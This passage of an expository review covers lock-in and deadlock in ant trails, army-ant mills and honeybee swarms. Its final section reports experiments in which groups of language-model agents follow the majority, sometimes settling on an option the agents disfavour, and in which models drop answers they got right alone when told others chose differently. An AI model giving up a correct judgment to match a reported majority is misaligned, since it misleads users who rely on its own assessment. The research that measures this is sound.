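Grüter and colleagues did test for symmetry breaking. They gave six *Lasius niger* colonies, each with 2,400 to 4,700 workers, a T-shaped trail with an identical feeder at each end. They repeated the two-hour trial with one, three, nine and 27 feeding holes per feeder. In each trial they noted which feeder had more ants after five minutes, then tracked its share of the feeding ants. That share averaged 51% with one hole per feeder, 59% with three, 62% with nine and 63% with 27.

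In 11 of 12 cases with nine or 27 holes, the feeder that was ahead at five minutes had more ants over the whole trial. The early lead thus outlasted this species' trail pheromone, so ants were probably renewing the trail.

But 62% is a mild preference. With the values of n and k estimated for this species, the two-branch model produces a 62% share only when S is about 12.4, barely above the threshold of 12. It would be an odd coincidence if S were that close to the threshold in both the nine-hole and the 27-hole trials. It seems more likely that something outside the model kept the split from growing, perhaps remaining crowding or ants wandering from one feeder to the other. The difference between the feeders also tended to shrink during the trials, although that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

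The shares rise gradually with the number of holes. Six colonies and four settings are too few to rule out a sharp threshold, because averaging colonies with different thresholds would also produce a gradual rise. Still, these results are better evidence that early differences persist than that colonies have two well-separated states.

Pharaoh's ants are even harder to fit to the theory. In *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants*, I'Anson Price, Grüter and colleagues (2016) tested 20 colonies of about 600 workers on a Y-shaped bridge. They used sugar solutions of three strengths in five combinations, gave each colony every combination once, and counted traffic on both branches for an hour. They considered a branch favoured if it had significantly more traffic than the other.

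| Sugar at the two feeders (moles per litre) | Trials with a favoured branch, out of 20 | Which branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1 | 13 | the richer in 12, the poorer in 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 6 | the richer in all 6 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 7 | feeders identical |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 9 | feeders identical |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | feeders identical |

When the feeders were identical, colonies showed no clear preference in 40 of 60 trials. Strong amplification should produce few even splits, so the colonies did not show the two distinct outcomes expected of bistability under these conditions. Colonies were no more likely to choose a feeder when the sugar differed fivefold (0.1 against 0.5) than when the feeders were equal, but all six that did choose went to the richer food.

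I'Anson Price and colleagues found that Pharaoh's ants divided their traffic more evenly between the two strongest solutions than between weaker ones. This was the reverse of the usual expectation that richer food would lead to stronger symmetry breaking, because ants lay more pheromone when they return from it. Some biologists had seen support for that expectation in a 2002 study by Portha, Deneubourg and Detrain, which found that *Lasius niger* colonies favoured one source more strongly when they collected sugar than when they collected protein.

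That reversal is less certain than the general weakness of symmetry breaking. The counts of nine and four trials are too small to establish a difference, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). An analysis of traffic shares found a much clearer difference (p < 0.001). That p-value is probably too small, because the analysis adjusted for differences between colonies but apparently not for the similarity of repeated counts within a trial.

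Crowding does not seem to explain the even traffic. The number of ants at the feeders rose with the traffic on the branches (correlations between 0.67 and 0.75), which suggests that ants were not waiting to feed. Correlations of that size allow for only a little crowding.

I'Anson Price and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Weber's law, under which the perceived difference between two stimuli depends on their ratio. One ant's deposit changes the ratio between the branches much more when both carry little scent than when both carry a lot. Two rich feeders would then give neither branch a large early advantage.

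Weber's law cannot be the whole explanation, because when k = 0 the ant choice rule depends only on the ratio between the trails, yet with n = 2 it still breaks symmetry at any trail strength. The ants' response would also have to be shallow, preserving chance differences without enlarging them much. This would match the simulations by Lanan and colleagues in which, with k = 0, adding foragers made the use of food sources more even. If so, the lopsided trials with weak sugar may reflect the small number of deposits rather than two stable states.

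Colony size may also matter. These colonies had 600 workers, about as many as the smallest colonies that sustained a trail in the experiment by Beekman and colleagues. Traffic was adequate, averaging more than 20 ants per minute in every treatment, but larger colonies might choose more decisively. Larger colonies of another species, the big-headed ant (*Pheidole megacephala*), usually settle on one of two identical feeders, and the side varies from trial to trial. They settle on one feeder even more consistently if they have explored the bridge before the food appears.

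### How crowding moves a colony

Grüter and colleagues also tested how a colony that is already busy at one feeder responds to a second. The second feeder opened 15 minutes after the first and had the same sugar concentration but three times as many holes. The response depended on how much room there was at the first feeder. Colonies moved away quickly from a feeder with one hole, but when the first feeder had nine, they kept most of their foragers there for the rest of the 90-minute trial. With three holes, the result was in between.

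The experiment is good evidence that crowding makes a colony switch feeders, but the nine-hole result is much weaker evidence that an uncrowded colony was locked in to a worse feeder. Up to eight ants could drink at one hole, so nine holes could serve 72 ants at once. The second feeder, with 27 holes, was better only in having more room, so a forager may have gained little by moving to it.

The move to the other feeder began with the ants that could not feed. They were about 3.2 times as likely as fed ants to walk there instead of heading home. Ants kept marking the trail even under heavy crowding, so the move did not depend on the old scent disappearing.

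The accompanying simulation, which had 500 foragers and time steps of about a second, makes the order of events clearer. In the most crowded case, most of the feeding ants were at the new source about 3.6 minutes after it opened. The scent on its branch became the stronger of the two only about four minutes later, so the new trail was a consequence of the move.

Simulated ants that could not feed ignored the trail and wandered at random, and some of them came across a second source. In this model, crowding therefore both weakened the popular option and turned some followers into independent searchers. The second effect seems to have mattered more. When Grüter and colleagues made these ants more likely to return to the nest instead of wandering, the colony took longer to switch.

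Two simplifications in the simulation probably made the trail attract ants more strongly than it would in reality. Each trail-following ant stepped toward the strongest scent in front of it, and each fed ant marked its whole route home. Even so, crowding could free the colony from the trail.

Crowding at the first source led a colony to switch only if it had enough foragers. In the most crowded setting, it needed at least about 150, because in smaller colonies too few ants failed to get food at the first source. When the sources had room for 72 and 216 ants, only colonies of more than about 2,000 foragers switched. In the two-branch model without crowding, extra traffic makes switching harder because it strengthens the trail the ants are already on. The effect of heavy traffic therefore depends on how many ants the food can serve.

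A colony of 500 foragers no longer switched once the two sources were about two metres apart, because the wandering ants seldom reached the second one. Moving both sources farther from the nest made little difference.

I’Anson Price and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Czaczkes, Grüter and Ratnieks which found that crowding makes ants deposit less pheromone. That would weaken a trail where it is busiest, adding to the effect of unfed ants wandering.

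### Noise, extra signals and informed ants

The main experimental evidence that noise helps ant colonies adapt comes from the big-headed ant. Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues (2009) found that its colonies can choose the better of two food sources even when conditions change during the experiment, which many other trail-laying species cannot do. Meyer, Beekman and Dussutour (2008), in *Noise-induced Adaptive Decision-Making in Ant-Foraging*, report that existing foraging models could not predict this flexibility. When they added random variation to the equations, the models matched the ants' behaviour qualitatively and quantitatively. They conclude that randomness is a key factor in allowing self-organizing systems to adapt.

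The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the experiments show flexibility and only the models connect it to noise. A model with noise that fits the data does not rule out a different model that fits equally well. Stronger evidence would come from making the ants' choices more or less random and measuring how quickly the colony switches. If there is a best level of error, as Deneubourg proposed, colonies should do worse both above and below it.

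Another possible explanation for the flexibility of big-headed ants is that they appear to use two trail pheromones. They lay a long-lasting one while exploring, which attracts nestmates weakly, and a short-lived one after finding food, which attracts them strongly. The exploration trail keeps a network of routes faintly marked, so the colony can build up traffic quickly when food turns up along one of them. When the food on a forked bridge moves from one branch to the other, colonies follow it, and they respond faster when it moves back. Grüter and colleagues suggest that both noise and the two pheromones may contribute to this flexibility, but say that the mechanism needs further investigation.

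A colony switches trails more easily when its food has moved than when it must leave a mediocre source for a better one. Ants that find no food on the old branch stop marking it, so the trail fades. In the feeder experiment by Beckers and his co-workers, the poor feeder still supplied food, so ants had reason to keep renewing the trail to it.

The same limitation probably applies to the repellent pheromone of Pharaoh's ants. *The Bayesian superorganism* (2020) describes it as a "no entry" signal that ants concentrate on the unrewarding branch at forks. It lasts more than twice as long as the short-lived attractive pheromone, and simulations indicate that it makes foraging more robust and flexible. The signal could also stop an attractive trail from becoming too strong. But if ants place it only on unrewarding branches, it would not drive them away from a source that still provides a little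 food.

Argentine ants may be able to leave even such a source. According to I'Anson Price and colleagues, a small proportion of foragers turn around on the trail while marking it, and so contribute a disproportionately large share of the scent. They cite a 2012 experiment by Reid, Latty and Beekman in which this behaviour made ants more likely to follow a new trail, even when it competed with one the colony had found first. Unlike random error, this mechanism depends on ants that have been to the better food and mark more heavily. In the two-branch model, these ants raise the new branch's S, and if they raise it enough, the colony no longer stays on the old trail.

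Foragers can also get information from one another without scent. *Naïve ants reach a food source quicker when encountering returning ants* (Sakiyama and Wada, 2025) reports such an effect in *Lasius niger*. The experiment suggests that a model based only on pheromone omits part of what influences a forager, though it does not test lock-in. Encounters could strengthen either an old trail or a new one, depending on where most of the returning ants come from.

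Comparisons between species support the idea that a steep response makes colonies inflexible. Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* recruit by tandem running, in which one ant leads a nestmate to the food. Their colonies send more foragers to the better of two feeders and shift them when the better feeder changes place. In these ants, as in honeybees, recruitment grows roughly in proportion to the number of recruiters. These species also differ from trail-laying ants in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish that the steep response causes the inflexibility.

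### Laboratory colonies and wild ones

Wild colonies seem more flexible than laboratory experiments suggest, but Grüter and colleagues say there is little information on how trail-laying ants distribute themselves in nature, and they rely heavily on field observations by Dreisig. Dreisig found that in several ant species, each worker gained energy more slowly when more workers were at a natural food source. This crowding could explain why wild ants spread out according to each source's yield.

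Much of this food is honeydew, a sugary liquid that aphids excrete. A patch of aphids produces a limited amount, and the amount that ants can reach seems to matter more than its quality. A natural patch therefore resembles the feeder with one hole more than the feeder with 27.

I'Anson Price and colleagues, by contrast, write that ants in nature often concentrate on one source when they have access to several unrestricted ones. The works they cite for this include the laboratory study by Grüter and colleagues, so it is not clear how much field evidence supports it. Both accounts could be right if ants gather at one source when food is plentiful at each and spread out when it is limited.

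Two features of the laboratory work besides unlimited food probably exaggerate lock-in. Grüter and colleagues withheld food from their colonies for four days before each trial, and I'Anson Price and colleagues did so for three, to make sure the ants would forage and recruit. A hungry colony with unlimited sugar is likely to build a strong trail and has little reason to leave it. The bridges also offered the ants only two places to go.

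Other features of the laboratory setup made switching easier. The feeders in the *Lasius niger* experiments were only about 30 cm apart, so an unfed ant could easily find the second one. Wild food sources may be much farther apart, and in the simulation a gap of two metres stopped a colony of 500 foragers from switching. Each trial also began on fresh paper with no old trails, while a wild colony may have been using the same routes for a long time. A wild colony could therefore be more flexible than a laboratory one among nearby patches of aphids and less flexible when the better food is far away.

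Foragers in the field can spread evenly even when amplification is strong, if crowding limits it, as happened when *Lasius niger* divided evenly between two one-hole feeders. A biologist could test for this by placing an unlimited feeder, where crowding would not limit feeding, beside one aphid patch. If that feeder drew most of the colony's traffic, and the ants stayed with it when a richer feeder opened nearby, the colony would be just as prone to lock-in as those in the laboratory. Control colonies would need to receive both feeders at once, and the trial would have to last longer than the trail pheromone.

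## Ant mills and deadlocked honeybee swarms

A colony locked in to a poor feeder still gets some sugar, but ants in a mill get nothing because the trail they follow leads back to where they were. A deadlocked honeybee swarm hangs from a branch without a home while its scouts promote two different sites. According to the hypothesis, both failures have the same structure as trail lock-in, in which amplification outweighs negative feedback and noise. Deadlocked swarms have nearly the opposite structure, while mills mostly seem to fit the hypothesis, though the evidence is thinner than their fame would suggest.

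### How two mills began and ended

Around 1920, a naturalist at the Kartabo field laboratory in British Guiana (now Guyana) tried to get rid of a colony of army ants (*Eciton*) that had settled beside an outhouse. Army ants make temporary nests out of their own linked bodies. The naturalist and his companions killed about three-quarters of the colony with chemicals. The survivors raided a wasp nest that afternoon, but late that night they were wandering with no common direction.

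At six the next morning he found them marching in a column up to six lines wide. Most carried eggs or larvae, as ants do when they move to a new nest. He followed the column down to the river and back, and found that its two ends joined on a fallen log near the old nest. The circle was 1,200 feet (about 370 metres) around. At the speeds he timed, a lap would have taken one and a half to two hours.

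The ants were still circling at midnight. By the second morning many had dropped their loads and slowed down, and later only a thin single file remained. Then one exhausted ant strayed from the circle along the beach. The ants behind it became confused, several followed its scent, and the rest of the column gradually went after them into the jungle. The naturalist never learned whether they survived.

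Schneirla (1944), in *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, described another mill in the open, of *Eciton praedator*. Lukeman, Li and Edelstein-Keshet (2008), in *A conceptual model for milling formations in biological aggregates*, report that it began when rain separated a group of ants from the main column of a raid, and that ants in such mills follow one another until they die of exhaustion. Mills usually seem to start this way. Delsuc (2003) explains in *Army Ants Trapped by Their Evolutionary History* that a mill arises when a disturbance cuts a group of foragers off from the main column of the raiding swarm.

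A raiding column normally has a nest at one end and prey at the other, so an ant that follows the scent will arrive somewhere useful. The poisoned colony had lost its nest, and Schneirla's ants had lost contact with the raid. Once the scent trail happened to form a loop, following it led the ants in circles, without any change needed in how individual ants behaved.

At Kartabo, the mill's column almost disappeared during an hour of heavy rain at noon on the first day, then formed again on the same circle when the sun came out. A self-renewing trail would recover in this way if enough ants stayed on it to keep it above its tipping point. But the scent may have outlasted the rain, in which case the ants could have left shelter and rejoined the old path. We would need to know how long the scent lasts on wet ground to tell which explanation is right.

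The way the mill ended fits the hypothesis better. A stray ant in a busy column attracts few followers because its faint scent competes with the scent of thousands of others. By the second day the column was thin, and a single error was enough to redirect it. The ants' copying, which had kept them on the circle, then helped lead them off it. But this reconstruction relies on one observer's account of one event, and he had no way to check which scent the ants were following.

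Exhaustion also helped to end the mill. It depends on how long the ants have been walking, so it would end a small mill as surely as a large one. This makes it different from the usual kind of negative feedback, such as crowding at a feeder, which gets worse as more ants arrive. A mill can therefore be stable against small disturbances for many hours but still be unable to last indefinitely.

### Why army ants stay on the circle

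Franks, Gomez, Goss and colleagues (1991) used circular mills to measure how an ant's running speed depends on the strength of the trail. *The blind leading the blind in army ant raid patterns* tests a model in which the huge raids of *Eciton burchelli* organize themselves through trail pheromone, without central control. The experiments showed that the relationship is sigmoidal, meaning that speed changes little while the scent is weak, rises steeply over a middle range and then levels off.

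The response of walking speed to scent could add a second kind of amplification to the mill. If an ant leaves about the same amount of scent on each centimetre it walks, faster ants would renew the circle more often, and the stronger scent would make them faster still. A sigmoidal response is steeper than proportional over part of its range, as bistability requires in the two-branch trail model. A mill might therefore have two stable states, one with slow ants and faint scent and the other with fast ants and strong scent. This is an inference from the shape of the response curve, and it depends on the curve's steepness and on how the ants deposit scent.

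In laboratory studies cited by Couzin and Franks (2002) in *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants*, ants followed a trail farthest when its scent was at an intermediate concentration. Their model suggests why. Each simulated ant compares the scent at its two antennae and turns toward the stronger side. In the middle of a very strong trail, the difference between the antennae is small and the antennae may be saturated, so errors can turn the ant sideways and off the trail. This gives a busy trail a form of negative feedback that the two-branch model leaves out.

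Army ants seem to make few such errors. Ants of some other species weave from side to side as they follow a trail, but certain army ants hardly weave. Couzin and Franks infer from this that these ants detect scent gradients accurately. They suggest that accuracy benefits army ants because they are almost blind and rely on pheromone to stay with the swarm.

If so, army ants are prone to mills because, as hypothesized, their noise is too weak to undo the result of copying. The support for this is indirect, since it comes from the shape of the ants' paths on ordinary trails. Nobody seems to have tested whether a mill breaks up sooner when its ants are made more error-prone.

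### Clockwise or anticlockwise

A mill could be bistable in two senses. The ants could circle either clockwise or anticlockwise, or they could form either a mill or an ordinary column. These involve different mechanisms, and only the second has much to do with failure, since ants are no better off circling in one direction than the other.

To model the choice of direction, Couzin and Franks placed 50 simulated ants at random on a 50-centimetre stretch of trail, facing either way. An ant that left one end came back in at the other, so the stretch behaved like a circle. The ants followed the scent and turned away from others that came too close. After a period of disorder, nearly all of them were moving in the same direction, with the direction determined by chance.

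Head-on meetings caused this. Once slightly more ants happened to be walking one way, those walking the other way met more ants head-on, and repeated meetings forced them to turn round. Each ant that turned made it harder for the remaining ones to keep their direction.

It matters that the meetings were repeated. If 60% of the ants walk clockwise, and both ants have the same small chance of turning round after any meeting, the majority loses as many ants as it gains on average, because every meeting involves one ant from each direction. The split then only drifts at random, as in the model of colonies with two-way recruitment.

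If an ant turns only after two meetings in quick succession, its chance of turning depends roughly on the square of the share of ants coming toward it. That is 0.6² = 0.36 for an anticlockwise ant and 0.4² = 0.16 for a clockwise one. Ants then switch from anticlockwise to clockwise at a rate proportional to 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 and switch back at a rate proportional to 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, so the clockwise majority grows. The simulated ants turn gradually instead of counting meetings, but repeated meetings make their response similarly steep.

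The ants agreed on a direction only when they turned away from one another at an intermediate rate and the zone in which each ant noticed others ahead was neither very narrow nor very wide. Their directions never became correlated when they turned very quickly, and they caused congestion when they turned very slowly.

In these simulations, ants followed a scent trail that they did not renew and that did not evaporate. The model therefore explains how ants on a closed trail come to walk in the same direction, but it assumes the closed trail and cannot predict how long a mill will last. Its positive feedback comes from collisions rather than from the scent, which would provide the feedback that keeps a real mill going.

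Couzin and Franks suggest that mills reflect an ability that colonies use to choose a direction for a raid. On a real raid, the ants also have some sense of where they are going. When an experimenter turns an ant round on a natural trail, it soon resumes its former direction, whether or not it has touched other ants. This individual information keeps collisions from forcing all the ants the same way, so ants returning with prey can walk against the outbound traffic. The trail settles into lanes, with returning ants in the centre and outbound ants on both sides.

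### Mill or column

Army ants can form an ordinary column or a mill, and the mill could trap them. Lukeman and colleagues point out that army ants form ordinary foraging trails from a wide variety of starting conditions, and that mills are rare. But when a closed loop occurs by chance, the mill is stable and long-lasting. If both patterns can persist in the same group of ants on the same ground, the group is bistable.

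Their own model examines when a mill can exist at all. It consists of *n* identical particles on a ring. Each particle responds only to the one in front, which attracts it from far away and repels it from close by with a force g(d) that depends on the distance d between them. A drag force, with coefficient γ, slows every particle down. A steady mill is possible only if there is a spacing d at which

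g(d) = γ²d / (2cos²(π/n)).

The right-hand side is the pull that each particle needs to overcome drag and keep turning. Adding particles makes the condition easier to meet, because the number multiplying γ²d falls from 1 with four particles to 0.76 with five and 0.54 with twelve. It never falls below 0.5, so group size matters much less once the ring has a dozen members. In one of the paper's examples, a mill is possible with five particles but not with four, so losing one particle could destroy a mill of five.

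The thousands of ants at Kartabo were far from any such limit. The model's particles respond directly to their neighbours and leave no scent, so the model is closer to a school of fish than to an ant trail. Lukeman and colleagues warn that many competing models can produce mills, so producing one does not prove that a model is correct.

Hysteresis between milling and other kinds of group motion appears in simulations. In *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2002) simulated animals that align with neighbours inside a certain zone, and slowly widened or narrowed that zone. At some widths, whether the group milled depended on how it had been moving before.

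Real fish may behave similarly. In *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish* (2013), Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues filmed golden shiners in a shallow tank. The schools switched between milling, swimming in parallel and swarming without order while conditions stayed the same, and larger schools milled more. This is good evidence of several persistent states, though not of hysteresis.

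No one appears to have tested ants for hysteresis between a mill and a column. An experimenter could do this by adding ants to an arena until a mill forms, then removing them until it breaks up. The ants would show hysteresis if the mill survived at numbers too low to have started it, and for longer than unrenewed scent lasts. The experimenter would have to replace tired ants with fresh ones throughout, because exhaustion alone would otherwise make the second half of the experiment different from the first. For now, the case that mills have the same structure as trail lock-in rests on plausible mechanisms and a few field observations.

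### Why a honeybee swarm can fail to choose

When a honeybee colony divides, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and gather in a cluster while a few hundred scouts search for cavities. A scout that finds a good one returns and performs a waggle dance, which directs other scouts to the site. They may then dance for it too. The swarm flies off when enough scouts have gathered at one site. If two sites keep about equal support, neither may attract enough scouts to trigger flight, or both may. Martin Lindauer, who studied swarms in Germany in the early 1950s, reported that one swarm took off while its scouts were still divided, pulled in two directions, and had to settle again.

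In a deadlocked swarm, dancing recruits scouts to each site roughly in proportion to the number of bees already dancing for it. This positive feedback increases support for both sites but preserves the ratio between them, so neither pulls ahead. Scouts that search alone also keep finding both sites. If they find them equally often, each site gains the same number of supporters, which is a larger percentage gain for the site with fewer, so the two sides drift toward equality.

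Scouts can prevent this with a stop signal. A bee butts her head against a dancer and vibrates briefly, which makes the dancer more likely to stop dancing. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) offered swarms two nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint to show which site a signaller had visited. Scouts aimed their stop signals mainly at bees dancing for the other box.

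Stop signals that act in this way create positive feedback for whichever site is ahead. If 40% of the scouts support site A and 20% support site B, a dancer for B has twice as many opponents as a dancer for A and receives stop signals twice as often. As B loses dancers, fewer bees are left to stop the dances for A, so A's lead grows.

### The critical rate of stop signals

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013) worked out how much stop-signalling a swarm needs in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*. In their mean-field model, a and b are the shares of scouts committed to the two sites, and u is the share still uncommitted. If both sites have the same quality v, the share committed to site A changes at the rate

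change in a = vu + vau − a/v − σab,

and b follows the same equation with the letters exchanged. The first term is independent discovery, the second is recruitment by dancing, and the third is the rate at which scouts lose interest, which is slower for a better site. The last term is the effect of stop signals, where σ is the rate of stop-signalling. Bees that have received enough signals become uncommitted again.

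When v = 2 and there are no stop signals, the swarm settles with about 46% of its scouts on each side and 8% uncommitted. This is its only steady state, and the even split would return if an experimenter moved a fifth of the scouts from one side to the other.

To see when this changes, compare the two sides. Stop signals remove equal numbers from both, so the lead of one side over the other, a − b, changes at a rate of (vu − 1/v) times its present size. The lead grows if the uncommitted share u is greater than 1/v², which is 25% when v = 2. Stop signals raise u by releasing scouts from both sides, and the larger side then recruits more of them. Solving for the rate at which u reaches 1/v² gives the critical value

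σ* = 4v³ / (v² − 1)².

For v = 2, the threshold value of σ is about 3.6. The even split is stable below this value, but above it a small lead grows until most committed scouts support one site. Either site can win, so the swarm is bistable above the threshold. The two sites hold 58% and 17% of the scouts at σ = 5, and 68% and 7% at σ = 10.

In this model, the signals break the even split only if scouts direct them at dancers for the other site. If scouts stopped all dancers equally often, including those for their own site, both sides would lose the same percentage of supporters, and the leading side would gain no advantage. The even split would then stay stable at every rate of signalling.

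A swarm needs less signalling to choose between better sites. The critical rate falls from 3.6 at v = 2 to 1.7 at v = 3 and 0.9 at v = 5, so a swarm with a fixed rate of σ = 2 would remain divided between two mediocre sites but choose between two good ones. Pais and colleagues argue that this can benefit the swarm, because waiting gives scouts time to find a better site. They also suggest that a swarm could increase its signalling over time, so that it eventually accepts one of the sites it has found. A deadlock is then a failure only if both sites are good enough, or if the harm from waiting exceeds the expected benefit.

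Seeley and colleagues observed scouts directing stop signals at their rivals, but the conclusion that these signals save swarms from deadlock comes from models. A more direct test would be to prevent or weaken the signals in some swarms and compare how often these and untreated swarms stay divided between identical boxes. This would be difficult, because anything that suppresses the signals might also disturb the dances.

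### Deadlock and lock-in in the same swarm

Deadlock and lock-in occur on opposite sides of a single bifurcation, at the critical rate of stop-signalling. In the model of Pais and colleagues, if a swarm's scouts all support a site of quality 2 before any discovers a second site, their response to the second site depends on the rate of stop-signalling.

| Rate of stop signals (σ) | If the second site is equally good | Quality at which the second site takes over |
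|---|---|---|
| 2 | support becomes even | anything above 2 |
| 10 | most scouts stay with the first | about 2.15 (8% better) |
| 20 | most scouts stay with the first | about 2.27 (14% better) |

At σ = 2 the swarm does not lock in to the site it finds first. A site that is 2% better ends up with about 46% of the scouts, against 35% for the other, regardless of which was found first. However, this lead may be too small to settle the choice. At σ = 10 the swarm commits firmly, but it stays with the first site it found even when the other is 5% better. At σ = 20 the difference in quality must be larger still before the swarm will switch.

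The barrier is lower than on a busy ant trail, where a new branch may have to be twice as good. The comparison is loose, because quality affects discovery, recruitment and loyalty in the swarm model but only the amount of scent in the trail model. In both models, though, whatever lets a group commit to one of two equal options also makes it slower to leave that option for a better one.

Each remedy therefore helps with one failure and worsens the other. More stop-signalling would help a deadlocked swarm but further entrench one that had locked in on a site too early. More independent discovery would help scouts leave that site, but would reinforce the tie in a deadlocked swarm.

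### Does colony collapse have two stable states?

Honeybee colonies can also fail by losing foragers faster than they replace them, and published models disagree about whether this involves bistability. *A Quantitative Model of Honey Bee Colony Population Dynamics* (Khoury, Myerscough and Barron, 2011) assumes that young hive bees start foraging earlier when foragers are scarce. With the model's standard values, the colony dies out if foragers die at a rate above about 0.36 per day. Below that rate it settles at a single size, which shrinks smoothly to zero as the death rate approaches the threshold. The model has no bistability, because small and large colonies in the same conditions end up the same size. *How Hives Collapse* (Dennis and Kemp, 2016) assumes that a larger colony raises new adults more successfully and loses fewer of them. This model is bistable, because a colony above a critical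 size recovers while one below it dies out under the same conditions. Counting dead colonies cannot show which model is right. A better test would expose colonies of different sizes to the same losses and see whether only the small ones fail. Even if the bistable model is right, colonies collapse because they fail to replace lost bees, not because too many bees support one option.

### Rewording the hypothesis

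As stated, the hypothesis covers trail lock-in. It probably also covers the persistence of an ant mill, where ants renew the scent trail they are following and make too few errors to escape, although no one has shown hysteresis in a mill. It does not cover deadlock, because a deadlocked swarm is stuck in an even split that amplification has been too weak to break, even though noise also keeps failing to end the split.

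Deadlocked groups lack competitive amplification, which is feedback that enlarges one option's lead over the others. Ordinary positive feedback can build support for every option at once, as the dances of a divided swarm do. A better hypothesis is that groups get stuck when competitive amplification is too strong or too weak for the choice they face. They cannot leave an option they have chosen if it is too strong for the negative feedback and noise that oppose it, and they cannot choose one if it is too weak.

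This wording covers more cases, but it could explain any failure if one could decide after the fact whether a group had been prone to deadlock or lock-in. An experimenter can test this independently by starting a group with most members at one of two equal options and watching for longer than old traces last. The split should even out if the group is prone to deadlock, while a group prone to lock-in should keep its majority, which should end up at the other option when the experimenter reverses the starting positions.

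## Experiments on majority-following among language-model agents

An experimenter can set the starting choice of every language-model agent in a group, which is hardly possible with ants or bees. This makes it easy to start most of the agents on one option and see whether that majority lasts. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of 50 agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, and also tested for hysteresis.

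All the agents in a group ran on the same language model, and each supported one of two options, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it which option each of the others supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The prompt gave no facts or arguments. The agent did not see its own earlier answer and had no memory of earlier steps. The other agents appeared under new random names each time, in a new order, so it could not follow any particular one.

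De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Gemini and GPT families on 100 pairs of options. Most pairs were political, and six were everyday choices such as cats or dogs. All the models answered with little or no reasoning beforehand.

This design avoids a problem with ant trails, where old pheromone can make a shrinking majority look stable. Only the list of current opinions carries over from one step to the next, so once every agent has answered again, any remaining majority comes from their new answers.

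### How an agent responds to a majority

Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, which is the number of agents supporting option A minus the number supporting option B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 (all for B) through 0 (an even split) to +1 (all for A). For nearly every combination of model and option pair, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

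where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The majority-following strength, β, says how steeply an agent's choice responds to the balance of opinion. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. The bias, h, is its preference for one option, measured in the group setting and apart from majority-following. It is positive if the preference is for A.

The bias h is on the same scale as m, so its size equals that of the opposing majority that would cancel the preference. Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. When the group is evenly split, the agent chooses A 69% of the time. If 60% of the others support B, then m = −0.2, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. If all the others support B, it chooses A only about 4% of the time.

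Physicists use the same formula for an idealised magnet in which every atom responds to the average of all the others. This mean-field model is close to exact for these agents, because each one reads the whole group's opinions before it answers, but it is only an approximation for ants, because no ant senses the whole trail network.

### When a group has two stable states

An agent that answers has an expected new opinion of tanh[β(m + h)], counting A as +1 and B as −1. Over a round in which each agent answers once on average, the balance therefore changes at the rate

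change in m per round = tanh[β(m + h)] − m.

The group is in a steady state when this is zero. If m then rises by a small amount δ, the agents' expected answers rise by β(1 − m²)δ. The disturbance fades if that is less than δ, so the state is stable when β(1 − m²) is less than 1. This is always true when β is below 1, and the group then has only one steady state.

When β is above 1, a group whose agents favour A may also have a stable state with most of them on B. That state disappears when β(1 − m²) reaches exactly 1, which happens at m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this value into the steady-state equation gives the largest bias at which the group can still be bistable:

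h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

| β | Largest bias that allows two stable states | Opposing majority that would cancel that bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 77% |

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the group is inside the boundary and has two stable states, one with about 99% of the agents on A and the other with about 6%. The tipping point between them is at about 29%, so a group that starts below that tends to move toward B, even though every agent prefers A. With h = 0.3, the group always returns to A eventually.

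### Groups that stayed against their bias

De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for each combination, then counted how many option pairs fell inside the boundary. The share was over 60% for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

They then checked whether groups behaved as the boundary predicted. In one example, agents running on Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly divided always moved toward the first option. When 70% of the agents started on the second, some groups ended up almost entirely on the first option and others almost entirely on the second. When 90% started on the second, nearly every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups using the same model ended up on renewable energy from every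 starting point. Groups using Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, always ended up on the first option in the gender pair.

A broader check used 20 randomly chosen pairs of options for each of the nine models, with ten runs per pair. Each run began with 95% of the agents on the option they tended not to favour. The calculated boundary separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that option from those whose groups returned to the favoured one.

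De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it stays on the side its agents favour less. A group of agents biased toward cats, for example, would be misaligned if it settled on dogs. The researchers also describe the agents as individually aligned, but their values for the bias, h, come from agents that were reading a list of other opinions. In tests of groups of 20 to 500 agents, this bias tended to shrink as the list grew longer, so it is not a fixed property that an agent would also show when questioned alone.

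In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) studied conformity in tasks adapted from classic visual experiments, where one answer is objectively correct. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, models that saw only the images, such as lines to compare by length, were right every time. When the prompt reported that other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too. This is better evidence that a majority can override a judgment a model makes correctly alone, but it concerns single answers and does not show whether a group stays wrong.

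### The hysteresis loop

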